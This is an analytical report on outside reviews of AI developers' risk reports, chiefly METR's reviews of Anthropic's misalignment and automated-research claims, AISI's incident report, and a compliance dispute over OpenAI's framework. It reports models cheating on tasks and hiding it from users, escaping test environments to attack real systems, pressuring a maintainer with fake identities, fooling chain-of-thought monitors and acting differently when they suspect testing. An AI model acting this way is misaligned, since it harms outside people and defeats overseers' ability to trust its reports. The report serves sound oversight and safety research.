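Outsiders could rerun the tests behind OpenAI's and Meta's scores, but they can judge a risk report only by its facts and reasoning. Anthropic has let METR, a third-party evaluator, review its risk reports several times since 2025. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but by late 2026 it was much less satisfied with the evidence.

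### What a risk report argues

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report describes itself as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules Anthropic sets itself for developing more dangerous models. It dealt with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend, whereas the policy had until then mainly dealt with people misusing a model. The report concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misalignment.

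Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition has 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, which in plainer words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
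2. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
4. Anthropic expects little harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain contexts.
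6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that affects a model everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Safeguards are only somewhat likely to stop a thoroughly misaligned model, so it matters a lot whether Anthropic has built one. Anthropic gives four arguments that it has not, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" from two of these arguments, only "somewhat unlikely" from the other two, and "very unlikely" from all four together.

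That is reasonable if the arguments are independent. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. All four would miss it one time in 16 if they fail independently, but half the time if they all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could defeat more than one check. Anthropic lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the report's limitations.

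The first claim has also become narrower. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at any highly complex task, especially one that needed more than "tens of minutes" of independent work. By August 2026, it argued only that its models were unlikely to have strong *covert* abilities.

### METR's first two reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), one of METR's aims is to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

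METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the pilot's conclusion and found its evidence rigorous enough. The main objection was that Opus 4 might do much of its misaligned reasoning "instinctually," without writing it in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR's draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, and Anthropic had dealt with many of the others before publishing. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but this time it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected that evaluation awareness had weakened the tests. METR would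 have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered automated research. A model that could do AI research by itself might speed up the development of more capable models, leaving people too little time to make them safe. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

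METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not fully automate AI research. It then reasoned that AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the risk was very low in those too. Anthropic could no longer establish the first step with its own tests of autonomous work because the model had reached the top of most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

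The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4," an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Five people chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five in direct messages to clarify what they had meant, with this result:

| | "Unlikely" | Another answer | No direct answer |
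| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's messages | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic then wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It had disclosed in the system card, a technical document published with the model, that five people first answered differently. It said there that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

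One of the five never said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." That may well be true, but then Anthropic had no answer from this person to the question it was reporting on, only an answer other than "unlikely." METR called the risk report's sentence inaccurate and suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

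The miscount involved one person, but METR classed it as a significant issue. The survey was the main evidence, and a single exception would make "none" false.

Anthropic's choice of whom to contact is a problem even if every follow-up message was neutral. Suppose 12 of 16 people really think the threshold is out of reach and four don't, but two people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. The errors cancel, so the first count is correct at 12 to 4. If the company then contacts only the four who didn't tick "unlikely," it finds the two who misread the question, and the count becomes 14 to 2. It misses the two opposite errors because it never contacts the people who made them.

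METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think this had happened, but it saw only summaries of the messages.

### What "unlikely" could support

The answer options weaken Anthropic's argument more than the miscount does. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible. Sixteen people could all have answered "unlikely" while believing the chance was 45%, which is not very low.

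METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, but considered the sample size a minor issue. Those priorities seem right, since surveying 1,600 employees with the same options would have left the same range of 0 to 50%.

The survey's wording may have biased the answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey," and employees were told at the start that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. A label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

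Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps. First, Anthropic had asked about full automation, but AI could greatly accelerate research without it. METR's example is a lab in which AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Second, Anthropic assumed that AI research was an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but said that Anthropic should have argued for it. METR did not investigate the point in depth because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

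### Agreeing on other evidence

In its original review, METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR benchmark results, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. These helped, but METR still needed its own tests and the record of public use to conclude that the risk was very low.

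So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not shown it. This matters more for the next decision than for Opus 4.6, because a company that accepts a survey like this one for a weak model could accept it again for a model that can replace a researcher.

The outside evidence also has limits of its own. Months of uneventful public use can support a conclusion in April, but they were not available to Anthropic when it wrote the report in February. They will never be available for a model that a company uses internally and does not release. And a lack of public reports is better evidence against full automation than against a gradual speed-up inside a laboratory, which outsiders might not notice. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving faster than before since October 2025, four months before the February report. (It thought that causes other than AI had probably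 contributed to the early part of this.)

### The correction

METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. The original version assessed the risk report as it then stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would revise the report to state that one respondent had never directly answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements.

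METR had found a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence in its original review, and it therefore rated the presentation "sufficient" in the updated one. It still judged the evidence inadequate for the conclusion, because "under 50%" does not mean "very low" even with the count corrected. METR said it expected Anthropic to make the changes but did not report that Anthropic had made them. It advised readers to use the original version.

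Publishing both versions was sensible. If METR had published only the updated one, Anthropic would have got credit for clear evidence, and readers would not have learned that the first account was wrong.

The review was already becoming outdated by then. In April Anthropic introduced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the February argument nor the review applied to the new model.

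### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low."

The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger model, called only Model 2, that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic's staff already used Model 2 heavily for tasks such as writing software and generating training data. SiliconANGLE says Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. That is plausible, but the article mixes up the report's threat models and gives the wrong month for Anthropic's disclosure of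 the incidents, so it is not a strong source for the company's reasoning.

It is hard to tell how large a change this is. METR had used both terms for the same risk in its 2025 review, writing "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic's February argument about automated research also switched between them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. The two ratings are a good example, since an outsider can see which way Anthropic's opinion moved but would struggle to say what evidence would prove either rating wrong.

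### The October review of misalignment

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

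This agreement is much less reassuring than the one in 2025. Most of Anthropic's argument concerns whether its models are misaligned and whether safeguards would catch them if they were. If METR is right, this part of the argument does little to show that the risk is low, and the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That can change with the next model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR assessment of public models, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Reviewers who judge risk to be low because capabilities are limited therefore need better measurements, which are becoming harder to get.

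Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If a method would probably produce a "low" rating whether the risk was low or moderate, that rating is weak evidence that the risk is low rather than moderate. The models could still be safe, but the reason for believing so would have to come from elsewhere, as it had with the staff survey.

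METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version were therefore likely to be too optimistic about the monitoring, and had no way to find this out until METR told them.

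### The November review and the factor of two

Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates," as quoted by SiliconANGLE. In August Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold but was less confident of this than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the lower confidence to the company's best task-based tests no longer being informative, the same problem that led it to rely on a survey in February.

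In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR based this on an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's research, which it published the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

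| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

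A threshold of two is inside the confidence interval, so these data can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI's share of the increase would bring it to 1.8 times the old pace, so a threshold that counted only AI's contribution might still be some way off.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, a qualification that news reports tended to omit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

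*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up research. The public August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

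Anthropic's public statement was accurate as a best guess, and the company publicly acknowledged that it had become less confident. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.97. The threshold is meant to give early warning, so the most useful thing a reader could know is how close the factor is to 2.

### Access, vetoes and redactions

METR worked under different terms each time:

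| METR's work | What METR saw | Companies' control over publication | What they removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of automated research, February report | Survey questions, a private supplement, written answers | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Review of misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November | Internal data, the private report, about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
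| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Internal models, their chains of thought, non-public evidence | Could approve which non-public evidence appeared | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |

A veto is worrying because the public sees only the reviews that are not vetoed. In the spring, though, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

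Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight, because METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new arrangements for outside evaluators. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, which shows that it allowed a harsh judgement to be published, but not that it was open with its evidence. The reviewers had seen only one document, so they had little confidential information to reveal.

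In the autumn METR had much better access but could publish much less of what it learned. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work, and the debate over METR's independence is not only about money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

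Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also serious. Competitors would want evidence about what makes AI research faster, and if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing that evidence could increase the risk that METR was assessing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

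Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Cotra had argued in September that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She also argued that publishing the evidence lets people judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

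### Evidence from other companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined the risk of "rogue deployments," in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission or control. According to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR grouped its findings by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

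Some of the evidence about motive comes from agents that cheated on their tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an AI that had to make a program run faster and instead disabled the test's timer so that the program would seem impossibly fast. Another had to recreate a program from scratch and tried to make its version secretly run the original. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The models often seemed to know that they were breaking instructions, and took steps to hide it from users.

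In March, METR had called the misalignment risk from this same model, Opus 4.6, very low. The two findings are compatible, because a model can fake a speed test and still be far from able to carry out a catastrophic plan. But the faked test fits METR's suspicion that Anthropic's alignment tests were missing some misbehaviour, and it shows how much the low risk rating depended on the model's limited abilities.

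The public learned less about the individual companies. METR gave each one a private report based on that company's models. The pilot also assessed one kind of risk across four companies, whereas in its reviews of Anthropic, METR went through the company's own safety argument claim by claim. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that no AI company's public safety claims adequately covered all the important questions about losing control of AI.

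### Criticism of what Anthropic disclosed

Much of the criticism of Anthropic in these reviews depends on material that Anthropic chose to provide. METR could find the miscount because Anthropic had published the survey result, disclosed the five initial answers in the system card, and privately given METR the questions and details of the follow-up. A company that had not surveyed its employees, or had not disclosed the result, would not have faced this criticism.

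The August report had the same effect on a larger scale. The Next Web considered Anthropic's admission that filters against biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations for eleven months the most serious thing in it. thezvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also draws on the company's own disclosures, including an instance in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

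Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had already disclosed three incidents from its cybersecurity tests and found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Ranking laboratories by how many faults outsiders have documented would therefore favour those that disclose the least.

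## Safety incidents and compliance claims checked from outside

While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found an incident that it had missed in its own search of 141,006 test runs. It had published the results of that search on 30 July 2026, and within six weeks it had corrected both the number of incidents and its explanation of them.

### Three incidents, then four

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the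 tests.

Anthropic identified three incidents within a day. It described them in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and revised the description in a longer assessment that September:

| Model | July account | September account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and reached its database | Also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
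| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code, believing the real internet was a simulation | Ignored strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it recognised that its target was real | Stopped, but carried on in most reruns |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not mentioned | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it covered only the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic explained in September that, to disclose quickly, it had relied on an "agentic" search, done by AI agents. That search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access.

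The 141,006 runs Anthropic checked were only the ones it knew to check, so the number is less reassuring than it sounds. The incidents happened because Anthropic was wrong about which tests were connected to the internet, and its search depended on identifying those tests correctly. Anthropic wrote in July that the earliest incidents dated from April, but the one it missed dated from January 2026.

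### What the wider search could rule out

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much better evidence than the July search, because it didn't depend on knowing in advance which tests were connected. But finding four known incidents is a weak check on how many unknown ones a search would miss. A search that misses 30% of serious incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it began the search.

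Using Claude as the reviewer is also a problem because it may be misled by the reasoning of the model under review. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of reckless behaviour missed the Mythos 5 incident. They had accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The wider search did catch that run, but nobody knows how well it did on cases where the answer was unknown.

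Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

### Incomplete, unsupported and false

Anthropic's July count was incomplete but not false, because the company wrote that it had found three incidents and that the post reflected its current understanding. A claim that there were only three would have been false, even if everyone at Anthropic believed it.

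In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems it attacked were part of the exercise, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The main evidence for this belief was Claude's written reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

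By then it had tested the explanation on Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the context. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only 1% that way.

The researchers also reran the model from the point just before it committed to its plan, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which its reasoning allowed for a real target rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour. The results still partly support the July explanation, because the model always dropped its original route when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then,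 it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

Anthropic seems to have believed the claim it later had to withdraw when it published it. By contrast, the Australian officials who misled the Ombudsman knew of the legal advice they held back. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it knew of the fourth incident in July, but that is the company's own account, which METR could test through its interviews.

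Anthropic says its July analysis had weaknesses because it wanted to disclose quickly. That is a good excuse for missing an incident but a weaker one for the reassuring conclusion, which Anthropic could have left out until it had done the experiments.

### Mythos 5 in the British tests

Anthropic could search only its own transcripts. While it was preparing the July post, Mythos 5 was also acting against real people in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. The tests set a similar challenge, with a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs:

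| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm.

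The misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents can't explain these, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's choices still contributed, since it had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in runs with the necessary instructions, so the mistakes are only part of the explanation. The rate of 9 in 43 was measured under these conditions and doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use.

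An explicit instruction might not have reliably stopped the model. When Anthropic reran its Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

AISI is an outside party on Mythos 5, but its account of its own precautions is self-reported. It admitted that it had not built live monitoring for these tests and that its security team noticed unusual traffic only afterwards. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

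### What the two October assessments agreed on

On 23 October both organisations published analyses of the British incident. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their assessments are less independent than two separate studies would be. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had exceeded the test's scope in nine runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the earlier Mythos 5 incident. The model had departed somewhat less from its task this time because it tried the permitted methods first.

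AISI's findings supported Anthropic's September explanation more than its July one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident with simulated websites so that nobody could be harmed. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

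Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A laboratory that only asks its model whether an attack would be acceptable could therefore get a correct answer but learn little about what the model will do during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

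| Model | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

### Better trained or better at spotting tests

Both organisations found that the Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better, but they explained the improvement differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic had offered some evidence for this in September, when it reported that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

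Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the newer Claude models' improvement to better alignment, because evaluation awareness might also explain it. In their scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so far more often. A model that suspects such a test generally doesn't attack.

Anthropic said that training may have helped, and AISI said that its results can't show whether it did. These statements don't strictly conflict, but they would lead a reader to expect different things from the newer models in real use, where there may be no test for the models to recognise.

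Something besides evaluation awareness likely improved between Mythos 5, which attacked in 60% of runs, and Opus 5, which attacked in 1%. If evaluation awareness were the whole explanation, Opus 5 would be as ready to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognise a test. It would then have to recognise the test in 59 of every 60 runs in which it would otherwise have attacked. This is possible, because planning an attack on a stranger may be exactly what makes a model suspect a test, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

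Anthropic's training experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because extra alignment training could lower the score on a test of biased reasoning partly by making the model better at recognising such tests. AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained its models and could not examine that explanation directly.

In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has not shown how its newest model, Mythos 5.2, behaves when it suspects a test compared with when it does not. Anthropic's audits, which examine a model's internal activity, found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The company did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

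A model that suspects an alignment test has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its targets are fake may see no harm in attacking them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it still had the second-highest attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks its targets are fake. Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated, but they were real.

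### What OpenAI had promised

More experiments could narrow the disagreement about Claude, but they would help much less with a dispute that began in February 2026 over what OpenAI had committed to do before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

Under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing a model rated "high" risk in an area such as cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, OpenAI more cautiously wrote that it was treating the model as high but had no "definitive evidence" that it reached the threshold. That caveat doesn't affect the dispute much, because OpenAI chose to apply the category and the safeguards that go with it.

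Those safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to the model's more advanced abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that these were missing and that the release had violated California's AI safety law. That law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, according to Fortune (2026).

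OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, Fortune reported. Autonomy here means roughly the ability to work independently for long periods. The two readings give different answers for only one kind of model:

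| Model with high cyber risk | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has long-range autonomy | Extra safeguards required | Extra safeguards required |
| Lacks long-range autonomy | Extra safeguards required | Not required |

Testing can help show which row GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in. If it has long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed the safeguards under either reading of the disputed wording. OpenAI's safety report said the model could take on "long-running tasks," which counts somewhat against the company, although a model can work for a long time while a person keeps steering it.

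If the model lacks that autonomy, whether OpenAI had to apply the safeguards depends on which column of the framework states the rule. No test of the model can show that, however good or bad its safety score. The relevant evidence is the text of the framework, what OpenAI said about it beforehand and how it had applied it to earlier models. There was no earlier practice in cybersecurity, since this was the first model OpenAI had treated as high in that area.

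OpenAI had published its interpretation in the safety report that came with the model, so it did not invent the interpretation to answer the complaint. But because this clarification came out with the release it permitted, it is weak evidence of what the rule meant before. OpenAI may have sincerely but wrongly believed that it was complying. Whoever enforces the law would have to decide whether it complied, and an evaluator such as METR or AISI could supply only the facts about the model's autonomy. OpenAI can rewrite the framework to remove the ambiguity for future models, but a new text would not establish what the old one required in February.

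## What exposed the discrepancies, compared across the cases

Nobody has settled whether OpenAI broke its own framework, because the dispute is about what a sentence means. The cases in the table below are clearer because in each one someone established that a developer's description of its system was false, misleading or unsupported. The time given for each case runs from the statement to the public finding, or from the system's introduction if the statement's date is unknown.

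| Case and self-description | How it failed | Who found out | Access | Time | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banjo: AI would alert police to crimes | The company later said it used no AI | Utah's auditor | A briefing and the winning bid | About 3 years | Utah had already suspended the contract |
| COMPAS: the score falls evenly with age | It falls much faster among the young | Rudin and colleagues | Scores and arrest records | At least 4 years | Northpointe called its equation informal |
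| Swedish benefit model: the agency rejected a finding of unequal treatment | It selected women more often, though they made no more mistakes | Lighthouse Reports | A dataset from the agency's supervisor | About 6 years | An inquiry, then withdrawal |
| DWP advances model: no immediate concerns | DWP left out disparities it had found | Public Law Project | A redacted internal analysis | Under 1 year | DWP published figures and kept the model |
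| Robodebt: officials assured the Ombudsman it was lawful | They had withheld and misdescribed legal advice | A royal commission | Compelled documents and testimony | About 6 years | Corruption findings and more compensation |
| Epic sepsis model: AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan Medicine | Michigan researchers | Their hospital's records | About 3 years | A new version |
| Merlin: website content not among the data it collects | It sent page content and form entries | Vekaria and colleagues | Recorded traffic | Unknown | No reply reported |
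| DeepSeek: a policy that did not properly disclose transfers | It sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate | South Korea's regulator | Documents from DeepSeek | 3 months | DeepSeek stopped sending prompts |
| o3: over 25% on FrontierMath | The released model scored about 10% | Epoch AI | The released model | 4 months | OpenAI confirmed that the model had changed |
| Llama 4 Maverick: a score of 1417 | The released version ranked 32nd | LMArena | The released model | Under 2 weeks | Stricter leaderboard rules |
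| Anthropic's survey: no participant thought the model met the threshold | One never answered that question | METR | Survey questions and private details | Under 3 months | METR expected a correction |
| Anthropic's tests: three incidents, mainly an operational failure | There was a fourth, and the explanation was too strong | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | Its own transcripts | 6 weeks | Anthropic corrected both |

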